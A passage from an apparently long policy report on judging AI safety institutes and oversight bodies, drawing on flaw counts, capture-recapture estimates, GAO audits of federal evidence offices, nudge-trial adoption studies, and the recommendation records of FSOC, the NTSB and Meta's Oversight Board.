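Suppose an institute finds 30 flaws in one year and 60 in the next. If the models contained 100 flaws in both years, the testers have improved from finding 30% to finding 60%, and the number of undiscovered flaws has fallen from 70 to 40. If the testers still find 30%, the models now contain 200 flaws, and the number of undiscovered flaws has risen from 70 to 140. The institute would publish the same figure in both cases, although the public is safer in the first and in more danger in the second.

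Having two teams test the same model separately can help distinguish these cases. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a model. In another invented case, a British team finds 20 flaws, an American team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The American team has found half of the British team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

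If only 3 flaws appeared on both lists, the American team would have found 15% of the British team's flaws. The estimated total would be 15 ÷ 0.15 = 100, with about 68 still undiscovered. This method assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so an evaluator should treat it as a minimum. The British and American institutes already run joint tests, and they could produce this estimate with little extra work if their teams worked separately until both lists were finished.

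An institute can also raise its count of flaws by testing models that are easier to access. Testers can start on a downloadable model the day it appears, without an agreement with its developer, while an unreleased model may require weeks of negotiation and a secure room. A flaw in either adds one to the total. A filter that fails on a single odd phrasing also adds as much to the total as one that fails on every request for help with a weapon.

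People who know that a number matters to their superiors will also find ways to raise it. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and a founder of programme evaluation, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it should monitor. Evaluators call this *Campbell's law*. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police clear up. Detectives could raise it without catching anyone else by offering a burglar leniency in return for confessing to a string of other burglaries.

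Staff at an AI institute could inflate their figures without lying. They could report one weakness in a filter as five if five different phrasings get through. They could stop retesting old repairs, since a retest that finds the repair intact adds nothing to the total. Developers could add to the inflation by blocking one phrasing and calling the flaw fixed. The pressure to do this will be greatest when funding depends on the result. The UK institute's current funding runs to 2030, and officials arguing for its renewal will want totals that have gone up.

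### Two invented institutes

The figures in this comparison are invented.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 60 | 20 |
| Serious flaws found | 10 | 15 |
| Serious flaws that developers fixed | 3 | 12 |
| Serious flaws as a share of all flaws found | 17% | 75% |
| Share of serious flaws fixed | 30% | 80% |
| Serious flaws known but still open | 7 | 3 |

B's work preceded four times as many serious repairs as A's and leaves fewer known dangers unfixed. But an annual report that gave only the first row would make A look three times as productive as B.

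Also reporting the total number of repairs would not correct the impression. Suppose developers also fixed 45 of A's 50 minor flaws and all 5 of B's. A could then announce 48 repairs against B's 17, with similar repair rates (80% and 85%), even though most of A's repairs were to minor flaws.

B has fixed 9 more serious flaws than A, and A has fixed 40 more minor flaws than B. B has therefore done more good if a serious flaw does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a minor one (40 ÷ 9). That seems a safe assumption if the serious flaws could help someone build a weapon, but it may not be if a serious flaw means that a filter often lets through rude language and a minor one means that it sometimes does.

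B's lead could still disappear. Its staff may use the word "serious" more freely than A's, in which case the two institutes need a common scale before anyone compares them. The developers B works with may also have good testers of their own. If they would have fixed 10 of the 12 serious flaws without B's help, while A's developers would have fixed none of the 3, then B is responsible for only 2 of the fixes and A for all 3. Counts by severity are much better than raw totals, but they don't show how many flaws developers would have fixed anyway.

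### What counting is good for

Counts have advantages, which is partly why older government evidence offices also rely on them. Staff can compile them from their own files in a few days. They are available in an institute's first year, long before anyone could detect a change in the risk of harm. They also give Parliament or Congress something definite to ask about when considering the next budget.

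Counts are most useful for detecting failure at the first steps of the logic model. An institute that tests none of the year's major models before release cannot lower risk through pre-deployment testing, and an evaluator can see that without a counterfactual. A count of thirty tests, however, would not prove that an institute lowers risk. If several major models had come out during the 17 days when the UK institute lacked access, the number of untested releases would have shown that the first step had failed. Similarly, a total of zero public assessments of American models shows that the US centre is not informing the public about them, however good its private advice may be.

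To be useful in this way, a count needs a denominator, meaning the total out of which the institute achieved its result. Five counts seem worth the trouble:

| What to publish | A result that would be a warning |
| --- | --- |
| Major models released in the year, how many the institute tested first, and for how many days | Most major models come out untested, or testers get only a few days |
| Serious flaws reported, on a published scale, counting each underlying weakness once | The total rises only because staff have changed the scale or split up flaws |
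| Serious flaws that developers repaired before release, and those still open 90 days after the report | Most serious flaws stay open |
| Serious flaws that outsiders later found in models the institute had tested | Outsiders keep finding what the institute missed |
| Assessments completed, and how many reached the developer or officials before the decision they concerned | Results regularly arrive after release |

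The fourth count would be the most uncomfortable to publish and is probably the most informative, because staff cannot improve it by choosing easy targets or counting one flaw as several. But outsiders may find few flaws because few of them are looking. The third count depends on developers reporting their repairs honestly, so someone has to check a sample of those repairs.

Institutes will object that such figures could help attackers, or embarrass developers, who might then withdraw access. Annual totals without company names would help attackers very little. They might still embarrass developers, since only a handful make the most advanced models and readers could guess which one had left flaws unfixed. If so, an institute could publish combined totals for all developers and show the full table in confidence to a parliamentary committee or an outside auditor, who could also check whether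 staff had graded the flaws consistently.

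## What evaluations of government evidence offices found

An evidence-building office is a government unit whose job is to produce evaluations and other evidence for decisions. The US has had such offices for decades, and auditors and researchers have studied them with methods that would also work on an AI safety institute. Most of these studies recorded what the offices had, such as staff, policies and plans. One group of researchers followed up on whether anyone had acted on the evidence and found that no one had in almost three out of four cases.

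### How far the comparison holds

Evidence offices and AI safety institutes both produce knowledge that other people have to act on. An evaluation office can show that a training scheme doesn't help people find work, but only the scheme's managers can change it. Both kinds of institution also need access to what they study, whether that is a programme's records or an AI model.

Government evaluators have some advantages over AI testers. They work for the same government as the managers they advise, and since 2019 the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (the Evidence Act) has required the 24 largest federal agencies to appoint evaluation officers and plan evaluations. AI developers are private companies that can refuse to work with a British or American institute, so they may act on fewer findings than government managers do.

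But a reported flaw is more specific than most evaluation findings, which could make developers quicker to act on it. An engineer can rerun the attack in an afternoon and see the filter fail, whereas a manager who learns that a scheme has a small average effect may not know what to do next.

A city can count how many people pay their fines after it changes a letter, but no institute can count the AI catastrophes that did not happen, so the comparison with evidence offices does not hold at the last step of the logic model. Studies of those offices can help predict whether people will use an institute's findings, but they are almost no help in predicting how far the risk will fall.

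### Asking the officials

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Program Evaluation* (2014) draws on a survey of the senior officials responsible for improving performance at 24 agencies, all of whom replied. Eleven agencies had a central evaluation office, and about half of those offices had stable funding. Seven agencies had no recent evaluation relating to any of their performance goals. Nine or ten agencies, depending on the type of decision, reported using evaluations at least moderately in budgeting, policy or management.

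Agencies with a central office or a senior evaluation leader tended to report more evaluations and more use of them. Three of the four agencies that had evaluations for all their goals had both, and the seven agencies with no evaluations had neither. Central authority may be important, as GAO concluded, but leaders who care about evaluation will probably both set up an office and read what it produces, so the office could be a sign of their interest rather than the cause of the extra use.

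About half of the officials also said their agency's use of evaluations had increased since 2010, and none said it had fallen. Yet half of them had been in their posts for two years or less, so they were describing a trend that began before they arrived. A 2013 GAO survey of managers below them found that their use of performance information, meaning the figures an agency collects to track its progress, had stagnated since 2007. The two surveys covered different evidence and periods, so both findings could be right. Still, an evaluator of an AI institute should ask the institute's leaders and the engineers who receive its reports the same questions, and expect their answers to differ.

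GAO surveyed managers again between July and December 2020, using a random sample of about 4,000, with a response rate of 56% (*Evidence-Based Policymaking*, 2021). An estimated 95% had at least one type of evidence about their programmes. Of those, about half to two-thirds reported using it for a given activity, such as allocating resources.

These figures sound high partly because "evidence" included routine performance figures and administrative records. Only about a third of managers had access to programme evaluations, according to GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), which still relied on the 2020 survey for this figure. If managers used evaluations as often as they used other evidence, the share of all managers who used one for a given activity would be between

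1/3 × 1/2 = 17% and 1/3 × 2/3 = 22%.

The share of managers with evaluations had hardly changed since 2013, when it was also about a third. The Social Innovation Research Center noted that GAO's next survey after 2013 found no statistically significant change, even though the Obama administration had spent years promoting evaluation. GAO changed parts of the questionnaire in 2020, so the comparison with that year is rough. Managers' use of performance information did rise at 16 of the 24 agencies between 2017 and 2020, the first increase since GAO created its index of use in 2007, according to the trade publication FedScoop.

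The Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of data in government, worked with evaluation officials' professional association to survey the officials in late 2021. Mumford and Hart, who wrote up the results, found that 68% of respondents' agencies had published an evaluation policy. But only 32 of the 158 officials contacted answered any of the questions, and 21 finished, so the 68% represents at most 22 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. This sample may also overrepresent enthusiastic officials, since those with a new policy to show have more reason to fill in a survey about it.

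Most of the offices surveyed were small. Sixty-three percent had ten or fewer employees working on evaluation, and about a fifth had more than 25. The UK's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, would be among the largest. The survey's best-known finding about staffing is misleading. According to its summary, three-quarters of officials had "five or fewer personnel or support contractors", but in the detailed results that figure (79%) covers only contractors, fellows and grantees.

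Nearly four in five of the officials called their office somewhat or very successful over the past year. But when Mumford and Hart asked how much evaluations influenced routine tasks, a large majority answered "somewhat" or less for every task, and budget execution ranked lowest. The officials may have been judging success by the evidence they produced, which they largely controlled, rather than by how others used it. One official wrote that the office had enough resources to conduct evaluations but not to get the findings to the people making strategic decisions.

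### When agencies assessed themselves

The Evidence Act also requires agencies to assess, every four years, their own capacity to produce and use evidence. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2024) audits the first round of assessments, which agencies published in 2022. Analysts coded the contents of 23 assessments, and a second analyst reviewed each one. They also interviewed officials at all 24 agencies, including the Defense Department, which had not published an assessment. GAO did not check whether the assessments were accurate.

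The agencies' methods varied and sometimes produced nothing useful. Nine agencies rated their own maturity from low to high. Nine surveyed their staff, and seven of those had difficulties, partly because multiple-choice answers could reveal a problem but not its cause. Five used structured interviews, which revealed causes but reached too few people to represent a whole agency. At 12 agencies, staff understood basic terms differently, and some confused evaluations with audits or other research, so a survey that counts evaluations there may include this other work.

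Three agencies also presented recommendations for improvement without fully describing the gaps behind them. Officials at two of the three told GAO that a more detailed version of the assessment existed for internal use, and that they had left the gaps out of the public version, sometimes because leaders or staff worried about how it would look. Some agencies paid for the assessments with money they had set aside for evaluations.

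Evidence work was so scattered that officials at 18 agencies struggled to find it all, but searching for it helped them understand what their own agencies were doing. Because each agency had chosen its own format for the exercise, outsiders could not always compare the agencies. AI safety institutes would have the same problem if each member of their international network assessed itself in its own way, so they should agree on the format and definitions first.

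GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees this work, find out what further guidance agencies needed and share lessons about methods. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented, after a council of evaluation officers held a session and a working group wrote a guide. The next assessments were due in February 2026. In late October, *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a current assessment at only eight of the 24 agencies.

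OMB had done everything GAO asked of it, but two-thirds of the agencies still had no current assessment. The guide probably didn't cause this, because the government had cut many of the relevant staff in the meantime. When an oversight council reports how many of its recommendations a government has "implemented", readers may likewise not learn whether the recommendations achieved their purpose.

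| Evaluation | Who supplied the information | What it measured | What it left unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, 2014 | 24 senior performance officials | Offices, staff, policies, share of goals with evaluations, reported use | Whether a particular decision changed |
| GAO, survey of 2020 | A random sample of managers | Access to evidence, skills, reported use | Whether managers' accounts were accurate |
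| Data Foundation, 2021 | At most 32 evaluation officials | Policies, plans, budgets, staff, self-rated success | Whether officials' view of their own success was right |
| GAO, 2024 | 23 self-assessments and interviews at 24 agencies | Strengths and gaps that agencies reported | Whether the self-assessments were accurate |

None of these four evaluations followed a piece of evidence to a decision and then to a result. The questions about use come closest, but an agency can truthfully report using an evaluation that it cited to support a budget request it had already decided to make.

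In *Federal Programs*, GAO also found that government programmes often track the money they spend and the people they serve but not whether those people's lives improve. Its example of progress is Securing the Cities, a programme that helps state and local governments detect nuclear terrorism. In 2019, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security was not collecting the information needed to judge the programme. By 2024, the programme had goals, performance measures and milestones. That is an improvement in management, but it doesn't show whether the cities have become better at finding nuclear material.

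Securing the Cities is a US programme for detecting nuclear and radioactive material. Nuclear attacks are so rare that a year without one is not evidence that the programme works. Its managers could learn more from an exercise in which testers try to carry a harmless radioactive source past the detectors. Similarly, an AI safety institute could ask a developer to plant known weaknesses in a model, then check whether its own staff find them.

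Some evidence offices can report their results in dollars. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, cites an estimated $725 billion in savings since 2011 from GAO's recommendations on overlapping and fragmented programmes. Crediting GAO with the full amount assumes that Congress and the agencies would have saved none of it otherwise. The group mainly argues that the government now produces plenty of evidence and that getting Congress to use it is the harder task.

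### Following 73 trials to see what happened next

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, did check individual decisions. They studied 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that uses research on behaviour to improve letters, emails and similar messages. In one trial, people with overdue traffic fines received either the city's usual letter or a simplified one, and the team compared how many in each group made a payment within three months.

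The team's records showed how well each message had worked but not whether the city kept using it. So, starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved to show them what it was currently sending. This took a year and an average of four exchanges with each department, but they got an answer for all 73 trials.

These cities adopted a tested message from only 20 of the trials, or 27%, even though the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the teams had dealt with legal and political obstacles before each trial began.

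| Group of trials | Share adopted |
| --- | --- |
| No positive effect | 25% |
| Positive effect, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 30% |
| City's contact for the trial still works there | 33% |
| City's contact has left | 19% |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Trial introduced a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

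The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. About 33 of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit, and the cities adopted the changes tested in roughly 10 of those. They also adopted the changes tested in roughly 10 of the other 40. An evaluator who counted all 20 or so adoptions as successes for evidence would be wrong about half of them, because the trials behind those had shown no clear benefit.

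Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a clear benefit and 25% of those that didn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a clear positive result made adoption only five percentage points more likely, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The study's 73 trials are too few to rule out a larger influence. When DellaVigna and colleagues split the trials into thirds by size of effect, they found that cities had adopted a message after 38% of the trials in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, though this gap could be due to chance. Six of the trials that led to adoption had tested several new messages, and in five of those the city picked the most effective one. Evidence may have helped cities choose between messages more than it helped them decide whether to send any.

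Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending that type of message. The researchers attributed this to inertia. A department that posts a reminder every month only has to change the wording, whereas one that sent a letter for the first time during a trial has to find staff and money to keep sending it. Two of the new messages had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and the cities dropped both. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge-unit staff, to predict the gap in adoption between existing and new messages. On average they predicted 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

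No one randomly assigned cities to change an old message or start a new one, so something else could explain the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues tested the most likely alternative explanations. The cost of paper and postage can't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either, because it also appeared among trials within the same city. When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

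The study also estimated that if cities had adopted every effective message, the outcomes they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual rise was about 0.89 points, a third of that. These estimates assume that the messages kept working as well as they had in the trials, and they don't subtract improvements the cities might have made on their own. Even so, the study measured the work of an evidence office by outcomes such as how many people pay their bills, which none of the four larger evaluations did.

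AI developers may show the same inertia. A company that updates its filter every month can add a newly reported attack to the next update. If the institute recommends something the company has never done, such as monitoring how customers use a model after release, the company has to hire and fund a team. Judging by the cities, it would block the attack and neglect the monitoring, even if the monitoring mattered more. An evaluator could test this by recording, for each finding, whether the developer already had a process for handling it. Developers may respond better than the cities did, because a flaw that could help someone build a weapon is likely to reach the company's leaders, while the wording of a reminder letter rarely gets a mayor's attention.

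Low adoption also occurs outside American cities. Linos, in a paper for the US National Academies, cites a study of 41 trials funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), in which fewer than a third of the tested ideas were adopted at scale. But DellaVigna and colleagues describe research in Brazil in which mayors became more likely to send taxpayers a reminder letter after receiving evidence that such a letter had worked. Evidence can therefore change decisions, at least when it concerns something inexpensive and reaches the person who decides.

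Britain's equivalent is the What Works Network, a group of centres set up from 2013 to supply evidence on subjects such as schools, health and policing. One of them, the Education Endowment Foundation, ran the Literacy Octopus trials to test whether supplying evidence to schools helped. Thousands of English primary schools received research-based advice on teaching literacy, ranging from printed summaries to events for teachers. The trials found no evidence that pupils' results improved, although a count of the schools that received the advice would have made the project look like a success.

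### Why evaluators need the whole record

The Behavioural Insights Team let researchers see all its trials, including the disappointing ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) shows how much this can matter. It compares 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the US, with trials of nudges in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the units' complete records.

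Selective publication explains an estimated 70% of the gap between the average effect in journals (8.7 points) and in the units' own trials (1.4 points), or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Small trials often produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those than trials that found nothing. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges themselves. A gain of 1.4 points is still useful for a cheap letter, but anyone who budgeted using the journals' figure would have expected about six times as much.

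Accounts of AI safety institutes so far are more like journal publications than complete records, because institutes and developers both choose which findings and repairs to publicise. Three impressive cases could be typical or the best three out of a hundred. To find out, an evaluator would need a list of every test and every finding, including those that led to no repair.

The list should also record what became of each finding. If an institute does not ask developers while the engineers involved are still at the company, an evaluator may not be able to find out later.

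### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the US government has dismantled much of its evidence system. LS (2026) describes the change in *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted*. LS used to head the Office of Planning, Research and Evaluation, which studied anti-poverty programmes at the health department, and recalls that twenty years ago many civil servants feared evaluators would only expose what their programmes were doing wrong. By 2024, using evidence had become part of the job.

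LS gives examples of decisions the office helped to shape. The office used research to help the Head Start pre-school programme develop a regulation on teachers' pay, and it worked with state welfare offices that wanted to measure whether people got jobs instead of whether they attended job-preparation activities. GAO's surveys never collected examples like these, which show an evidence office's influence far better than a published policy does. But the examples come from someone with an obvious interest in the office's reputation, and they don't show whether children or job-seekers ended up better off.

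In its 2024 audit, GAO used USAID as an example of how to keep evaluations independent, because outside teams carried out the agency's evaluations. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

Staff numbers are available for the whole government, but they are hard to interpret. In *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, Hart (2026) counted employees in 97 occupations relevant to producing and using evidence. Their number fell 16.6%, from 565,021 in January 2025 to 471,293 in August 2026, while other federal occupations shrank by 10.7%. At that lower rate, the evidence occupations would have kept about 33,000 more people.

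The 33,000 staff the government lost came from 97 occupations, which include experts in many fields who may never have worked on an evaluation. The public data do not identify programme evaluators separately, so they can't show how many of the 33,000 were evaluators. The figures show that people with relevant skills left in disproportionate numbers, but not whether the government targeted evidence offices because of their work.

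The law has been better at keeping posts filled than at keeping the work going. Ma and colleagues checked whether the 24 agencies were meeting five requirements, including a current plan for building evidence and three designated officials. No agency met all five, and together they met 59 of the 120 requirements. The agencies had filled 60 of the 72 official posts, but only ten had a current learning agenda or evidence plan. A filled post doesn't guarantee much activity, because the official may have other duties, as more than half of the respondents to the 2021 survey did.

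Outsiders are also finding it harder to see what remains. When GAO reviewed a 2024 law on agency performance, it asked OMB for information in December 2025 and again in March 2026. By June, OMB still hadn't provided all of it.

The health department's research office was well established, with years of studies behind it, yet the department tried to dismantle it. Good evidence may still give an office some protection. Testing this would require comparing the cuts at offices whose work agencies used heavily with the cuts at offices that agencies ignored, and no such comparison exists.

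An evaluator should therefore be cautious about using an institute's budget to judge how well it works. If ministers renew the UK institute's funding in 2030, that will show they valued it, but they could value it even if its work had made no one safer.

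## Formal reviews of oversight councils and public AI bodies

Evidence offices help governments run programmes better. An oversight council for AI would have a harder job, because it would have to help prevent disasters, including some kinds that have never happened. The closest precedent is the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in 2010, after the financial crisis, to identify and respond to threats to the financial system. Government auditors have reviewed it several times since 2012.

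### How an audit works

An audit checks an institution's actions against a set of criteria, which may come from a law, the institution's own charter or a published standard of good practice. Auditors read the institution's documents, interview its staff and the people it deals with, and judge whether it met each criterion. Government auditors can often see confidential papers that academics and journalists cannot.

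GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) is a typical formal review. GAO, which also audited the evidence offices, has its own principles for bodies that guard against financial crises. One is that such a body should evaluate the effectiveness of everything it controls. To assess the council on this and other questions, the auditors sent questionnaires to 14 of its 15 member agencies and requested documents from the last, the Treasury. They also interviewed two committees and four outside experts, and read eight years of agendas, minutes and presentations. The work took 20 months. The auditors found that the council had reviewed itself three times, once in 2013 and twice in 2022. It failed the criterion because each review covered only part of its work and it had no process for deciding what to review or when.

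Findings like this are hard to dispute because they rest on written records. Auditors can use such records to establish whether a committee met, whether its members discussed a risk and whether a regulator followed their advice, but not what would have happened without the council. They also have to assume that their criteria matter, since a council could follow all of GAO's principles and still miss the next crisis.

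### What auditors found at the Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the heads of the US financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. It can make nonbinding recommendations and can designate a nonbank company as a potential threat to the financial system, which places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. A separate Office of Financial Research supplies data and analysis. The research office had 162 employees in 2024 and the council had 36, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

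GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012), its first review of the two bodies, made ten recommendations. GAO later closed nine of them as implemented, which looks like an excellent result.

One of the nine recommendations was that FSOC should name the agency responsible for each of its own recommendations and set a deadline. GAO closed it because FSOC's 2014 and 2015 reports named agencies for some recommendations and a committee had assigned agencies to track them, although deadlines were still missing. GAO's 2023 audit examined 164 recommendations that FSOC had made on six kinds of risk between 2015 and 2022.

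| What the recommendation contained | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name of a particular agency or other body | 22 | 13% |
| A reference to FSOC members or bank regulators as a group | 23 | 14% |
| A reference to the industry | 29 | 18% |
| No indication of who should act | 90 | 55% |
| A date or timeline | 12 | 7% |

FSOC's staff replied that the agencies help write the recommendations and know which ones apply to them. That may be true, but when FSOC doesn't name the agency or state a deadline, outsiders cannot check whether the agency acted on time.

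GAO also asked FSOC in 2012 for a framework to measure the effects of its designations, starting from a baseline. GAO closed this recommendation after FSOC issued guidance in 2019 committing itself to a cost-benefit analysis before each designation. FSOC has designated no company since 2014, so it never had to do one, and it dropped the commitment in 2023.

By contrast, GAO closed only one recommendation as "not implemented", although it accepted that two other bodies had achieved the recommendation's purpose. The recommendation asked FSOC for a more systematic way to report emerging threats. FSOC did not produce one, but the Federal Reserve started a financial stability report and the research office built a colour-coded chart of 58 risk indicators. GAO did not check whether the indicators could predict trouble. On its own, the score of nine out of ten would mislead readers about all three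 of these recommendations.

The effects of FSOC's strongest power, designating companies for Federal Reserve supervision, are just as hard to judge from its record. FSOC designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and by 2018 all four had lost the designation, one of them by winning in court. The Federal Reserve never finalised the stricter rules it was meant to write for them. Yet one of the four, GE Capital, sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86% before its designation was removed. If it did this to escape supervision, FSOC made the financial system safer without enforcing any new rules. But GE Capital may also have had business reasons to shrink, and Prudential, another of the four, grew while it was designated.

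The bank failures of 2023 gave FSOC a more direct test. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 4.75 percentage points in a year, and three American banks failed between March and May. FSOC had seen the danger and in its 2021 report advised regulators to make sure financial institutions paid attention to higher interest rates. According to its staff, its committees and members discussed the subject at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its 2022 report, FSOC recommended that supervisors ensure banks were managing this risk soundly.

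FSOC had formally met its duty to identify the threat. Its advice reached the right people, since the bank supervisors sit on the council, but it was vague and non-binding. FSOC usually publishes its annual report in December, so supervisors had only about three months to act on the 2022 report. GAO suggested that the council check whether its procedures for issuing and following up recommendations were good enough. No audit could show how many more banks might have failed if FSOC had never raised the subject.

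GAO's main recommendation in 2023 was that FSOC should regularly review its own effectiveness. In March 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open. FSOC officials had pointed to actions by the new Treasury Secretary, such as revisiting the 2023 guidance and rescinding two committees' charters, but GAO did not accept these as a systematic review.

The most recent audit comes from the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, a group of internal watchdogs from the member agencies of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. The committee's charter required quarterly meetings, so it missed about 18 meetings. FSOC explained that it had no company to consider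 and that two other committees were watching for threats. The inspectors accepted this, partly because member agencies said in a questionnaire that the council could do its job without the meetings, and suggested changing the charter.

This may well be the sensible answer, since meeting with nothing to discuss would not protect anyone. But the audit does not explain why there was nothing to discuss. The Congressional Research Service offers three possible reasons why there have been no designated companies since 2018: no company was dangerous enough, although the largest had generally grown; FSOC's members did not believe that designation reduces risk; or designation had become politically impossible. The committee's lack of meetings is consistent with all three.

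The inspectors also declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, the first of their three questions. They set up the audit in March 2024 and published it in July 2026. In between, FSOC proposed replacing the guidance, and it was still working on the final version that July (U.S. Treasury, 2026). An audit of an AI institute that took as long would describe tests of models that few people still used.

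### The share of recommendations adopted

Councils often report the share of their recommendations that others have adopted. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot order changes, has done so for decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate for every year from 1988 to 2008, all between 80.5% and 82.5%. A rate this steady is probably cumulative, covering the board's whole history. If so, it would barely change even if recipients rejected most of one year's recommendations.

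The rate also depends on which recommendations it counts. The board monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page. If the rate counts only closed recommendations, a recipient can delay without lowering it.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted differently and found worse results. Of the recommendations the board had made to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years, it had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. The board's own figures cover other recipients and years, so the two don't conflict, but the repeat crashes matter more to passengers than the average does.

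After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 50 recommendations and insisted that all of them were needed to prevent another such accident. In July 2026 the NTSB said that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" behind the collision. Carrying out 45 of the 50 would give an adoption rate of 90%, but the remaining five could be the ones that keep aircraft apart.

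Meta's Oversight Board offers a closer parallel to an AI council, because it advises a technology company that can ignore its advice. Meta set up and funds the board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations. That figure can include recommendations that Meta explores for years and then drops.

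By the Oversight Board's own count, 74% of its 317 recommendations to Meta have been implemented, are in progress, or describe work that Meta reports it already does, according to *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. In the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its co-chairs explain that they require Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, which is a real improvement on taking the company's word. But the 74% also includes unfinished work, and a recommendation added nothing if Meta was already doing the work.

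How much these definitions matter is clear from the 89 recommendations that Meta tracked in the second half of 2025.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed only 24% of the recommendations. Adding those in progress brings the share to 79%, and adding the long-term ones brings it to 98%. These are not lifetime rates, because they exclude the many recommendations Meta had dealt with earlier. Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only 14% of those on policy. Some of the policy recommendations may be newer, but if publishing information is easier than changing the rules, the board could raise its completion rate by asking Meta to publish more.

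Meta reports at least one result beyond adoption. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the board's guidance with better notices to users whose posts Meta had removed at a government's request. Notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. Without a comparison, it isn't clear how much of the rise the board caused.

### How easy recommendations raise the rate

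Suppose a council makes ten difficult recommendations in its first year and the government adopts three, a rate of 30%. In the second year, the council makes another ten difficult recommendations, of which the government adopts two, and 30 easy ones, of which it adopts 28. The government has adopted fewer of the recommendations that require real change, but the council appears far more influential because the overall adoption rate has risen to 75% (30 out of 40).

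Many of FSOC's recommendations are so easy that an agency can hardly fail to adopt them. Nearly half of the actions in GAO's sample were to assess, monitor, coordinate or consider something. The Congressional Research Service found that FSOC most often tells agencies to monitor a problem or continue what they are doing. Coordination can keep two regulators from each assuming that the other is watching a risk, but a high adoption rate would not be evidence of that benefit.

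A better score would give important recommendations more weight, count only the part that someone has verified, and subtract what the recipient would have done anyway. For each recommendation,

score = importance × share completed × (1 − chance it would have happened anyway)

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Recommendation | Importance | Share completed | Chance it would have happened anyway | Score | Highest possible score |
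| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep monitoring new models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish a list of qualified testers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Make developers report serious incidents within three days | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Delay releases until developers fix serious flaws | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |

Under the usual method, the council would announce that three of its four recommendations (75%) were complete or in progress. Its weighted score is 3 out of a possible 14 (21%). A minister or reporter should ask about the last recommendation, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

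The importance ratings and probability estimates are judgements, so the council's staff should not supply them. Two outsiders could rate each recommendation separately before the government responds, and the council could publish both sets of ratings. Parts of this approach already exist. The Oversight Board asks for proof, and the NTSB has used a separate category for recipients that had complied before it issued the recommendation.

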